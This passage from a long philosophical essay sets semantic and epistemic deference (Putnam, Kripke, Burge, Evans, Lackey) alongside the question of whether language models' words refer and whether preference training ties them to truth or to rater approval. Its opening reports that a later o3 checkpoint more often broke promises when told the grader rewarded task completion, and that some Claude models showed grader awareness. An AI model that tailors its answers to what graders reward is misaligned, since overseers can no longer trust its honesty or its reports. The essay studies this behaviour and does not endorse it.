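| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents claimed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when documents claimed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and the choice was often explicit in the late model's written reasoning. By then, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader.

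This is probably the best evidence so far that training can produce one ingredient of an evaluation simulator, a model whose behaviour depends on what its evaluator would approve, but it doesn't show a complete one. The conflicts were about coding style and promises, so Højmark and colleagues didn't test whether a model would state a falsehood because its raters believed it. The grader was a program rather than a person, and the results cover only coding tasks. Models also given safety training may behave differently, though they are harder to test. GPT-5.5 treated a similar conflict as a test and wrote the code in the users' style.

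Højmark and colleagues also review signs of the same tendency in other companies' models. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's activations during reinforcement learning and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the model had been using that representation to score well.

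More reinforcement learning could have this effect because a habit such as adding error checks to code raises reward in some tasks, whereas working out what the grader wants raises it in nearly all of them. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a simple mathematical model, in which reasoning about reward can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided training is varied enough.

Honesty is also rewarded in nearly all tasks if the graders are right. Training on varied tasks therefore favours simulating the graders' beliefs over honesty only if at least some graders make mistakes that the model can predict.

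The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives some idea of how much those mistakes matter. The model's developers used an equation from population genetics to predict how behaviours spread during reinforcement learning from how common each behaviour was beforehand and how much extra reward it earned. After fitting one constant to a single run, they could predict whether training would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour under different reward functions. Across 318 runs, their predicted gains in the different parts of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

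In the standard form of that equation, the odds of one strategy against another after t steps are

odds at the start × exp(c · s · t)

where s is the difference in their average rewards and c is the speed of learning. Suppose raters make predictable mistakes on 5% of questions. A simulator earns the reward on all the questions and an honest model on 95% of them, so s is 0.05, and simulation spreads however rare it was at the start. If the raters cut those mistakes to 1%, it spreads a fifth as fast. If they eliminate them, s is zero and the odds stay where earlier training left them. Real models don't choose between two fixed strategies like this, but the calculation suggests why careful rating could delay an evaluation simulator for a long time without making a model that already simulates its raters any more honest.

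## What can be borrowed by deferring to others: meaning, knowledge or both?

People often talk about things they couldn't identify for themselves. A patient who knows only the name warfarin can ask a pharmacist whether it is safe with ibuprofen, and the question is still about warfarin. This is semantic deference, which means letting your words mean what better-informed speakers mean by them. If the pharmacist says no, the patient may also learn that the two drugs interact. Believing the answer takes epistemic deference, which Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, describe as recognising that someone else is better placed to answer a question and accepting their judgment as your own.

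Semantic deference is possible only if a word's meaning can depend on something outside the head of the person using it. The view that it can, semantic externalism, has become very common. The New Statesman (2025) quotes the philosopher Sarah Sawyer as saying, "We're all externalists now." The view owes much of its popularity to work that Hilary Putnam, Saul Kripke and Tyler Burge did in the 1970s.

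### Water, aluminium and elms

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, set out to refute a pair of common assumptions. One was that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state. The other was that a word's meaning determines which things it is true of. If both were right, two people in exactly the same psychological state would have to be talking about the same things.

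Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that its lakes hold a liquid whose long chemical formula he shortened to XYZ, instead of H₂O. XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst, and in 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar, on Earth, and his exact double on Twin Earth had the same thoughts and feelings about what they called "water". Yet Oscar's word referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ.

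If a traveller had brought Oscar a glass of XYZ, Oscar would have wrongly called it water. His word referred to H₂O because of how people teach such words. Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means that liquid and anything else that is the same liquid. Chemists may need decades to find out which liquids are the same, but the answer doesn't depend on what Oscar believes. If the glass turns out to contain gin, the lesson doesn't count, because the speaker meant the stuff that people usually call water.

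In 1750 there were no experts on this question for Oscar to defer to, but Putnam's next example does involve experts. Suppose Twin Earth's "aluminium" pans are made of molybdenum, and most people can't see the difference, but a metallurgist from Earth could easily detect it.

Putnam then moved from science fiction to an everyday example. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and he had exactly the same concept of both, roughly that of a common deciduous tree. Yet if he had called a beech an elm, he would have been wrong, because his word "elm" was true only of elms. Nothing in his head could have restricted the word to elms, which is why he said that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

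Putnam explained the elm case by what he called the division of linguistic labour. Many people care whether a ring is gold, but only a few need to know how to test it. Everyone else can consult them when in doubt, so the community has a way of recognising gold even though most of its members don't. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which needs a crew to run, and complained that philosophers had treated all words like hammers, which one person can use alone. He accepted that some words, such as "chair", involve no such division.

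Ordinary speakers do seem to treat some words this way. *Explaining Expert Categorisation* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Barbara Malt told people about a plant that looked halfway between a marigold and a dandelion. They thought it made more sense to ask an expert which it was than to call it whichever they wanted.

### Names that pass from speaker to speaker

Kripke had already argued for something similar about proper names in *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave at Princeton in January 1970. He was attacking the view that a name refers to whoever best fits the descriptions a speaker associates with it. An ordinary person may be able to say only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something", which fits thousands of people, and still be talking about Feynman.

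The description a speaker associates with a name may fit only one person, and that person may not be the one the speaker is talking about. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that a man called Schmidt really found the proof, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript. According to the description view, these people have been talking about Schmidt whenever they said "Gödel". Kripke thought they had plainly been talking about Gödel and saying something false about him. He also gave the real example of Giuseppe Peano, whom many people know only as the discoverer of certain axioms about numbers that Richard Dedekind had found first. These people have a false belief about Peano rather than a true one about Dedekind.

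In Kripke's alternative picture, parents name a baby and talk about the child to their friends, and the name spreads from speaker to speaker. Someone far along such a chain refers to Feynman because the chain leads back to him, even if they have forgotten where they first heard of him. Each person who learns the name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from, so someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark starts a new use.

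Kripke didn't claim this was a complete theory. A chain leads from "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but he thought children who use the name probably aren't talking about the saint.

Defenders of descriptions can reply by including the chain in the description. P. F. Strawson suggested that one speaker's reference may borrow from another's, so that by "Gödel" you might mean the man Jones calls "Gödel". Kripke objected that people forget or misremember their sources. Suppose you learned "Cicero" from Smith, who meant the Roman orator, but you think you learned it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. The description "the man Jones calls 'Cicero'" picks out the spy, although you are talking about the orator.

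Robert Nozick pointed out a version that is harder to refute. If anyone worked out the correct conditions for reference, a speaker could mean "whatever meets those conditions", and that description would always pick out the right thing. Kripke replied that this would be a completely different sort of description from the ones his opponents had in mind. Such a description would also be compatible with Putnam's main conclusion, because Oscar and his double could both mean "the liquid at the other end of the chain that brought me this word" and still be talking about different liquids.

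### A patient who is wrong about his own disease

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argued that other people's use of a word can affect what someone thinks as well as what they say. His example is a man who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, such as that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles, but who also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

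Burge then imagined the same man in a community where doctors and dictionaries also use "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments. The man's body, experiences and words are the same up to the moment when he reports his fear. But nobody there uses the word to mean arthritis, and he has no other word for it, so he has no beliefs about arthritis. He believes that he has what his community calls "arthritis" in his thigh, and he could well be right.

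When the doctor corrects him, the actual patient accepts that he was wrong and doesn't complain that he has been misunderstood. This counts against trying to keep meaning inside the head by saying that he has a private concept that covers thighs, under which his fear was correct. His belief doesn't depend on the correction, though. Burge remarks that the argument would still work if the man had dropped dead as soon as he voiced his fear.

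### What does deference require?

A speaker who can't recognise an elm can still mean elms by "elm", but normally only if other people can recognise elms and the speaker has some link to those people. The link can be very indirect. Putnam didn't have to know any botanists, and Kripke's speakers can forget who they learned a name from.

The speaker also has to adopt the word as other people use it, which Kripke described as intending to keep its reference. In *The Vagaries of Reference*, Michaelson (2022) interprets Kripke as requiring this intention when someone learns a name, not every time they use it.

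Burge's patient is also willing to accept correction, but it is less clear that deference requires this. A more stubborn patient might insist that the doctor is wrong and that he does have arthritis in his thigh. He would seem to be disagreeing with the doctor about arthritis, which he could do only if they were both talking about it. He would stop deferring if he said that he didn't care what doctors call arthritis and would use the word in his own way, much like the aardvark's owner. He probably defers as long as he treats other people's use of the word as the standard for his own, even if he won't accept correction.

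Putnam thought a speaker could use a word while knowing little about what it refers to. He had hardly any information about elms himself, and he thought that for molybdenum it might be enough to know that it is a metal. The philosopher Gareth Evans required more, at least for thinking about a thing. He held that you must be able to distinguish it from everything else, and *The Significance of the Division of Linguistic Labor* treats this principle as the crux of his disagreement with Putnam. Yet Evans agreed that it is easy to acquire a name and use it to refer to someone. Sainsbury (2025) argues that Evans's two views conflict if being able to use a name also enables you to think about the person it belongs to.

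### When a mistake becomes the meaning

Evans also found a name that seems to meet Kripke's conditions but no longer refers to the place it originally named. According to a history Evans quoted in 1973, "Madagascar" named part of the African mainland until Marco Polo misunderstood a report from Malay or Arab sailors and applied the name to the island.

In Michaelson's simplified version of the story, Polo meant to use "Madagascar" just as the sailors did, and everyone who learned the name from him meant to do the same. The chain of uses then leads back to the mainland, but the name now refers to the island. Evans concluded that "the causal theory unamended is not adequate" (quoted in a University of Washington handout).

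Because of Polo's book, European maps showed a large island labelled "Madagascar" off the east coast of Africa. The Portuguese captain Diogo Dias reached the island now called Madagascar in about 1500, but his crew called it Saint Lawrence, and people only later gave it the name on the maps. Burgess, in *Madagascar revisited* (2014), places the decisive change in the 16th century, more than 200 years after Polo's travels.

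Evans's view can explain why a persistent mistake changed what "Madagascar" refers to while the mistake about Peano did not change what "Peano" refers to. On this view, as Yang (2017) describes it in *On Causal Theories of Proper Names*, a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it. Most of what people now believe about Madagascar comes from the island, whereas the mistaken belief about Peano still comes from Peano, because it grew out of his own published work.

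Burgess instead explains the contrast between "Madagascar" and "Gödel" by distinguishing beliefs and intentions about a particular thing from those about whatever fits a description. People landed on a particular island, drew it on their charts and called it "Madagascar", whereas in Kripke's story nobody ever met Schmidt and called him "Gödel".

Michaelson defends Kripke by allowing that people can name a thing without meaning to. Whether an utterance was a mistake or the start of a new use can depend on what happens afterwards. In the same way, Louis Armstrong's improvised singing on "Heebie Jeebies" counts as the first scat music partly because of what other musicians did later. On this account, Madagascar got its name because people came to rely on the word in their dealings with the island.

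On all these explanations, deferring to others can protect the meaning of a speaker's words from the speaker's own errors, but not from an error that the whole community adopts. Burge's patient was wrong because doctors still used "arthritis" only for joints and dictionaries still defined it that way. If everyone had come to share his mistake and dropped the old use, the word would eventually have come to cover the ailment in his thigh.

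### Experts as instruments

Jerry Fodor proposed a different account of what experts contribute in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994). He held, roughly, that a thought is about whatever reliably causes thoughts of that type. Elms and beeches look the same to Putnam, so it seems that both should cause his "elm" thoughts, and those thoughts should be about either tree rather than elms alone.

Fodor's answer was that Putnam can tell the trees apart, because he can ask a botanist. The elm causes the botanist to say "elm", and hearing this causes Putnam to think "elm". Putnam uses the botanist as an instrument, much as a chemist who can't see whether a liquid is acidic uses litmus paper. The botanist's knowledge only helps connect Putnam's thoughts to elms, and doesn't become part of what his word means. A device that detected elms without understanding anything could do the same job.

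On this view, to defer about elms, Putnam only needs access to something that responds to elms and not to beeches, and a willingness to rely on its responses. Deference doesn't require a community with shared rules about who settles questions about trees.

Fodor's idea can also extend to the name "Madagascar". Polo could have checked his use of the name with the sailors, who would have applied it to the mainland. Later Europeans relied on charts and travellers whose information came from the island, so their thoughts came to be about the island.

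But the proposal fits some of the other cases less well. An instrument can go wrong without changing what anyone is thinking about. If a botanist lies to Putnam and calls a beech an elm, Putnam acquires a false belief, but it is still about elms. Fodor could explain this with an idea from his earlier work, that errors depend on correct uses but not vice versa. The lie can mislead Putnam only because botanists' use of "elm" normally depends on elms.

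Oscar is harder to explain, because in 1750 he had no instrument that could distinguish water from XYZ. Explaining his case requires an account like Putnam's, on which the liquid around him fixed the meaning of "water" without any help from experts. A castaway who once learned the word "elm" but will never meet a botanist again raises a similar doubt. On Kripke's picture, the castaway's word still refers to elms, because the chain of speakers that passed it to him is already in place. Fodor would have to count what the castaway would do if a botanist turned up.

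### Can someone pass on knowledge they don't have?

People can pass on a word's meaning while knowing little about what it refers to. Someone who thinks Feynman invented the telephone can still teach others his name, and they can then ask who Feynman really was. For the same reason, semantic deference doesn't require epistemic deference. You can let botanists settle what "elm" refers to and still reject a particular botanist's opinion that your elm is dying.

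Many philosophers have thought that knowledge is different from meaning. Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, quote Robert Audi's claim that a speaker can't give you knowledge of something by telling you about it unless the speaker knows it too. On this view, testimony can pass on knowledge but can't create it.

Jennifer Lackey challenged this view in *Testimonial knowledge and transmission* (1999). In the best-known version of her example, Stella, a schoolteacher, believes in creationism as a matter of faith. She accepts that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against it and thinks a teacher should teach what the evidence supports. After consulting reliable books, she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella doesn't believe this, so she doesn't know it, since knowledge requires belief. Yet her pupils believe it because she told them,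 and they seem to know it.

Those who hold that testimony can transmit knowledge but not create it can reply that Stella didn't know the fact, but the biologists behind her books did. As Graham and Bachman (2019) put it in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, the knowledge "skips a link" in the chain. Paul Faulkner, who gives a similar reply, concludes that somebody earlier in the chain must know the fact, but the person you hear it from need not. Lackey instead holds that the pupils know because what Stella tells them is reliable, and that they don't inherit their knowledge from anyone.

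Audi doesn't concede even that much. Stella would presumably teach whatever her school required, true or false, so pupils who rely only on her word don't know what she tells them. If they also have reason to think the school teaches only truths, they may know it, but their knowledge doesn't come from testimony alone. Sebastian Kletzl suggests instead that Stella is really telling the class what biologists have found, and she does know what they have found.

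Peter Graham invented a teacher who makes his own discovery, to avoid the reply that somebody else knew. Mr Jones rejects evolution but understands the fossil record well. On a field trip he finds a fossil and correctly tells his class that an extinct creature lived on that spot millions of years ago. He doesn't believe this, because he doesn't think the Earth is that old. Nobody told him about the fossil, so if the children now know that the creature lived there, they are the first to know it.

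Carter and Nickel worried that Mr Jones isn't a practising scientist, so they invented a stronger case in which a religious physicist detects a particle whose existence contradicts his faith. Two equally religious physicists repeat the experiment and approve his paper for publication, and Stella teaches the result. All of them follow the evidence in their work, but none believes the particle exists.

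Burge once defended the rule that someone in the chain must know the fact, but he gave it up in 2013 because of cases like these. He argued instead that different people in the chain have different pieces of the children's knowledge. Mr Jones, for example, knows what the fossil looks like and where he found it, and palaeontologists know how old such fossils are. This seems a reasonable compromise, because it keeps the idea that the children depend on what others know without requiring any one person to know the conclusion.

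Knowledge can also fail to pass from someone who has it. Fred Dretske described George, a wine lover who can always recognise a Médoc and knows that it is a Bordeaux. But George thinks Tuscany is part of Bordeaux, so he would call a Chianti a Bordeaux too. One evening he drinks a Médoc, and the next day he tells a friend that he had a Bordeaux.

George knows he drank Bordeaux. But he would have told his friend the same thing if he had drunk Chianti, so Dretske concluded that the friend doesn't come to know what George drank. Despite George's confusion about Tuscany, "Bordeaux" still refers to wine from Bordeaux, both when he says it and when his friend repeats it.

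## Does feedback connect a model's words to the world or only to its raters?

George's friend can talk about Bordeaux after hearing the word from someone confused about where it comes from. If people can borrow a word that easily, perhaps a language model can too. It may not need human feedback to do so, since the word already appears many times in its training text.

### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?*, argue from the example of a student called Luke. Luke first hears of Giuseppe Peano in a one-sentence article, where he reads that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. He texts this to a friend. The text is false, because Gödel found the proof, but it is a false statement about Peano. Luke's word "Peano" therefore refers to Peano, although the only substantial thing Luke believes about him is wrong. If ants crawling through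 sand happened to leave marks that looked like the same sentence, the marks wouldn't be false, because they wouldn't be about anyone.

A model might train on the same article and produce the same sentence. Sceptics think this output is like the ants' marks, because the model has received only strings of symbols, and their arrangement doesn't determine what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that Luke received only a string of symbols too. His word refers to Peano because people have used it for Peano, and their use led to the article. The model's training text has the same history, even if nothing in the model could detect it. Luke can't detect it either, since he thinks the name leads back to whoever found the proof.

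Mandelkern and Linzen don't regard this as decisive. They think the answer depends on whether a model belongs to a community of speakers the way Luke does. To show that isolation is no obstacle, they imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the outside world only through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to write messages about Peano, most people would accept that he was referring to Peano. But Izzy is a person, so the example can't show whether something without a human mind could also refer to Peano.

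### Does a model have to intend anything?

Mandelkern and Linzen accept that reference may require something like Kripke's intention to keep a name's existing reference. But they say this intention must be simple enough for small children to have, who never think about reference or speech communities. They leave open whether a model could have such an intention.

Ostertag argues in *Language Models and Externalism* that a word's history can't determine what it refers to unless speakers also have the right intentions. History explains why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, the liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth, since nobody on Earth ever came across XYZ. But it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, since every sample anyone pointed to also contained oxygen and the word's history leads back to both. Deferring to chemists doesn't obviously help, because chemists themselves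 use "water" more or less strictly depending on the experiment, and speakers would need some way of deferring to the right uses. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models can have the right intentions or if reference doesn't require deference, but doubts that either is the case.

The oxygen problem is a gap in a purely historical theory, but it mainly concerns how a community first gives a word its meaning. Luke doesn't have to solve it, because the word "water" already refers to H₂O when he picks it up from other people, however they settled its reference. A model might also get the word with its reference already settled, provided it has whatever allows Luke to borrow words.

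Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models lack the intentions needed to give their words meaning. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that Sita said something false, even though her listeners would naturally take her to mean the cricket bat. They conclude that her intention helps determine what her word means. They extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, and something has to settle which one the speaker is using.

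The intention needn't be conscious. It can consist simply in Sita saying "bat" because she is thinking of the animal. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have even this. A model splits text into tokens that often don't match meaningful units, and it represents "bat" by the same vector (a list of numbers) whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same type of network can also process proteins or brain scans, and it has no information about which kind of data it has been given. When a chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal that can fly, its readers supply the meaning, as they might with the ants' marks. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz meaning" and accept that people can learn from it.

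The claim about vectors is true only of the first step, when a model has one vector for "bat". Its later layers adjust that vector to the surrounding words, as Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a study of BERT, an early language model, in which the adjusted vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. A model can therefore be in different internal states when it produces the two kinds of "bat", and those states affect what it writes next. Such states are fairly close to unconscious intentions as Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe them, although they would deny that either state is a thought about an animal.

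In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), Patrick Butlin argued that a model that performs only linguistic tasks can't understand human language, but that a chatbot could share people's concepts, because it relies on the people it talks to for information about the world. Because it can't perceive, it would understand those concepts incompletely, like Burge's patient. One of Butlin's conditions is deference to experts. As Søgaard describes it in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025), a chatbot that learns that experts don't apply a concept to certain things must be disposed to stop applying it to them. Søgaard thinks that ordinary language models also meet this condition, if the experts include the people who wrote their training text. Butlin has since modified his view, according to Grindrod.

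Butlin's condition has the advantage that researchers can test it without first deciding whether models have intentions. But it is harder to meet than it looks. To defer to experts, a model must give more weight to a rheumatologist than to a user who merely insists, whereas a sycophantic model such as Claude 1.3 accepts correction from anyone.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever would drop the requirement of intentions. They think existing externalist theories are too closely tailored to human speakers and need revising before they are applied to AI. Hattiangadi and Schoubye report that, on the revised version, a system can denote the object that is the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. A model's "Peano" would then refer to Peano because most of the information associated with the name comes from him.

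Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a name such as "Muhammad" has many sources, so either none is dominant or the name always refers to a famous boxer, even when a model is used to report another Muhammad's credit score. Cappelen and Dever could perhaps reply that a model stores separate information about people who share a name, as the work on BERT suggests it can. Søgaard's objection is harder to answer. If a causal connection to text were enough, even a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would count as understanding language.

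Grindrod's own proposal requires more than a causal connection. It uses Evans's distinction between the "producers" of a naming practice, who deal with the named thing directly and can add to the information associated with the name, and its "consumers", who only use the name and that information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod thinks a model can be a consumer of names in general, because it has stored the relevant information and can use it flexibly, but never a producer. Grindrod drops Evans's requirement that speakers intend to take part in the practice. Of the proposals that rely on text alone, this one seems the most plausible, because it explains why a model that has learned only about full stops isn't referring to anything, and it accounts for models' dependence on people who have dealt with the world directly.

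### How ratings could give a model's states a purpose

If Grindrod is right, a model's words can refer before any rater has seen its answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière give raters a much larger role in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (first posted 2023, final version 2026). They ask what could make a model's internal vectors be about things in the world, whether or not anyone interprets them that way. Their main argument has five steps.

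1. An internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state has the function of carrying it.
2. A state acquires this function through selection, which means that it exists or persists because carrying the information was useful in the past.
3. A language model's states carry information about the world, because people who live in the world wrote its training text.
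4. Training on preferences for accurate answers selects states that help the model produce accurate answers.
5. Those states therefore have the function of tracking facts, and the answers they help produce are about the world.

The first two steps come from teleosemantics, a family of theories that philosophers developed mainly for animals. In these theories, hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. Functions also explain how a representation can be wrong. Evolution selected cells in the visual cortex for detecting edges, so they misrepresent what is there when some optical illusions make them respond where there is no edge. Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it, because smoke doesn't have the function of indicating fire.

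The third step relies on the fact that people also get much of their information second-hand. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think and talk about it because information about it has reached them through a chain of other people. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in such a chain.

They illustrate the fourth step with direct preference optimization (DPO). In their example, judges rank answers only by which contains more truth and less falsehood. Training a model on these rankings with DPO favours whatever internal states help it produce the preferred answers. The model's success, which previously meant predicting the next token, now depends on how things are in the world.

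The argument doesn't require the model to be accurate. Just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood, a model that sometimes invents facts can still have states whose function is to track facts. If such a model generates the false claim that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, it has still represented warfarin, but incorrectly. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that none of this shows that a model understands anything or has a mind.

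Coelho Mollo and Millière think pretraining alone might sometimes be enough to connect a model's words to the world. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from written records of games. Researchers found states inside the model that encoded the position on the board. When they altered those states so that a piece changed sides, the model's predictions changed to fit the new position. But Othello has strict rules and only a few kinds of object, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the same process to work in ordinary text only in limited areas.

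Because functions depend on history, two identical models could differ in what they represent. Suppose one model goes through pretraining and preference training, and another ends up by chance with exactly the same weights after pretraining alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the second model would lack whatever meaning the first had gained from preference training. Søgaard finds this absurd, because people could share copies of both models online, and identical files would then differ in whether they referred to anything. The result is odd, but Putnam's Oscar and his double were also exactly alike, and their words referred to different liquids. Anyone who accepts that example can't reject this one just because the models are identical.

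### Is feedback too small a part of training?

Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a "relatively marginal procedure" and that it would be odd if it determined whether a model's words mean anything. People raise the question because models are so impressive, and pretraining is mostly what makes them so. GPT-3 wrote apparently meaningful text before anyone had trained it on human feedback.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have meaning doesn't depend on how impressive the system is. Many simple animals have internal states that represent things, and a complicated system could produce impressive output without representing anything. A short period of training can introduce a new standard of success even if it adds little to what the model can do. This answers the objection as Grindrod states it, since teleosemantics doesn't require selection to take up most of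 a system's history.

The small scale of feedback may also limit how much of a model's knowledge it can reach. Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict their claim to subjects where preference training emphasised accuracy. If meaning came only from ratings, and raters skipped questions about drugs, a model's states about warfarin might represent nothing, even if its states about Paris represented Paris.

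Training could avoid this result by selecting something more general, such as a mechanism for telling true from false in any subject. But the mechanism Du and colleagues found was already there before post-training, which hardly changed it. In a later commentary on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that helpful states "persist" through fine-tuning because of the information they carry. That would count as selection, since hearts also persist because they pump blood. But a state can also persist because nothing disturbed it. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on ratings of accuracy and another on ratings of something unrelated, such as tone. If the mechanism weakened only in the second copy, the accuracy ratings were probably helping to preserve it in the first.

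### A connection borrowed from the raters

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training involves real selection but denies that the world does the selecting. Cojocariu is a master's student writing in a Romanian philosophy journal, a more modest source than most in this debate, but the objection deserves an answer.

Frogs that strike at shadows go hungry, so over many generations natural selection favours frogs that strike at flies. That feedback comes directly from the world, whereas a model is trained on the judgments of raters, who compare its answers with what they already believe. The raters have experience of the world, but the model receives only their judgments. Cojocariu concludes that the model's only connection to the world is through its raters.

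Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. They soon use words differently, because "outside" now means a lethal near-vacuum and storms bring dust instead of rain. The model might keep suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until it trains on text the settlers have written.

But a model that gets its connection to the world through people is still connected to it. Someone who had read only old books about Earth would make the same mistakes on Mars, but would still be talking about air and storms. Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that a model depends on people for its link to the world. They ask whether its states have a meaning that doesn't depend on an interpreter. A state can have such a meaning even if people helped it acquire one, just as a dog that learned to find explosives for treats from its handler is still detecting explosives.

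Unlike the model, the dog can smell the explosives for itself. Its handler also usually knows where they are. If the handler often rewarded the dog for picking out harmless bags that look suspicious, it would be much less clear what the dog had learned to detect. Cojocariu's remark that training selects text that "satisfies" its evaluators raises the same doubt about models.

### True, or judged true?

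Philosophers have long argued about what the frog's detector represents. Frogs snap at pellets as well as flies. In the ponds where frogs evolved, the small dark moving things were mostly flies or other food, so we can describe evolution as having selected the detector for detecting flies or for detecting small dark moving things. A frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it if the detector represents flies, but has represented it correctly if the detector represents small dark moving things, even though the pellet isn't food.

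Even if raters made no mistakes, their ratings wouldn't settle whether the states that produce a model's answers have the function of tracking facts or of tracking what raters accept as fact. Every approved answer would be both true and judged true by raters, so nothing in the history of selection would favour one description over the other. Similarly, error-free ratings can't distinguish an honest model from an evaluation simulator.

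When raters make mistakes, the training history fits "judged true" better than "true" as a description of what was rewarded. An approved falsehood gets as much reward as an approved truth, and a truth that raters reject gets less. The judges in Coelho Mollo and Millière's example care only about accuracy, but DPO still uses only their choices. RLHF with a separate reward model adds a third candidate, "scored highly by the reward model".

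One common argument for reading the frog's state as "fly" rather than "small dark moving thing" is that the frog's ancestors benefited from eating flies. Small dark moving things were no use to them unless they were food. In preference training, approval keeps a state in place, and truth helps only by making approval more likely. The same reasoning therefore favours reading the model's state as "judged true" rather than "true".

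Developers' intentions might still give a model the function of giving true answers. Thermometers that a factory sets by a faulty standard are still for measuring temperature, even though their readings are wrong. Developers who use raters as evidence of what is true, in Coyne's sense, could likewise say that their model is for giving true answers. Where raters act as an authority, there is no fact beyond their judgment for the model to track, and "judged acceptable" is the right description. The difficulty is that Coelho Mollo and Millière want functions to come from natural history, not from human interpretation. They count developers' design choices as part of that history, but developers' purposes are often mixed, as OpenAI's were for InstructGPT.

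Coelho Mollo and Millière dismiss worries about exactly what a state represents. They see theories of representation as scientific theories, so presumably the best description of a state is the one that best explains what the system does. Whether a state tracks facts or raters' judgments is then partly an empirical question, because the two kinds of state should behave differently on questions that raters predictably get wrong.

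The same model can contain both kinds of state. In the models that Mallen and colleagues trained to imitate "Bob", some states tracked the facts, and others must have helped produce Bob's wrong answers. But tracking the facts helped those models because they also had to answer "Alice" correctly.

This suggests that ordinary ratings can give a state in the model the function of tracking facts only if being right made approval more likely. Similarly, a detector that had never helped a frog catch a fly couldn't have the function of detecting flies. If raters did no better than chance on a subject, being right made no difference to the reward, so preference training on that subject can't have selected anything for tracking the facts, whatever the developers intended.

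Pretraining doesn't avoid the ambiguity either, because a state that helps predict text may have the function of tracking what people write about a drug rather than what is true of it. Othello-GPT is an exception only because the game records it learned from followed the rules, so they always matched what was possible on the board. Automatic checks of code or arithmetic apply a standard that doesn't depend on opinion, but they reward answers that the checker accepts instead of answers that raters judge true, and accepted answers can be far from correct, as Egashira and colleagues found.

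There may also be no exact human description of what a model's states track. In their commentary, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of these states could be partly "alien", because models' training histories differ so much from people's. A state might track a mixture of fact and likely approval that nobody has a word for.

### Whose mistake is it?

Suppose a model tells a user that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and most raters approved of that answer in training. If the states that produced the answer have the function of tracking facts, they have failed, and the error is the model's even though training rewarded it. If their function is to track what raters judge true, they have worked correctly, and only the raters are mistaken. Now suppose the model correctly says that knuckle cracking is harmless, but its raters would disagree. Its states have succeeded if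 their function is to track facts and malfunctioned if it is to track the raters' judgments.

The sentence about knuckles is false in either case. If Grindrod or Mandelkern and Linzen are right, "arthritis" in the model's output means what it means in English, because the model learned the word from people who use it that way. The raters also had to read the answer as a claim about joints to judge it, so even a state that tracks only their judgments is tracking judgments about joints. The ambiguity affects what counts as success for the model's internal states, not what its sentences are about.

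Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that the model hasn't made a mistake about arthritis, because it hasn't made a claim. On their view, the false claim comes from the reader, who treats the output as if a competent speaker had written it. A reader who acted on that claim could still be harmed.

### Could raters change what a model's words mean?

The mistake about knuckles is a false belief about arthritis, and false beliefs usually don't change a word's meaning. Millions of people could believe it and still be talking about arthritis, just as Luke is talking about Peano. A mistake about which ailments to call "arthritis" is more likely to change the word's meaning. Raters would make this kind of mistake if they shared the belief of Burge's patient and consistently approved answers that apply the word to pains in the thigh.

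According to the historical theories, the model's word "arthritis" would still mean arthritis, because doctors and medical books would go on using it only for joints, and a few dozen raters are a tiny part of the community the model learned the word from. Cappelen and Dever's principle gives the same result, because ratings carry so little information that medical writing would remain by far the larger source of what the model learned about arthritis.

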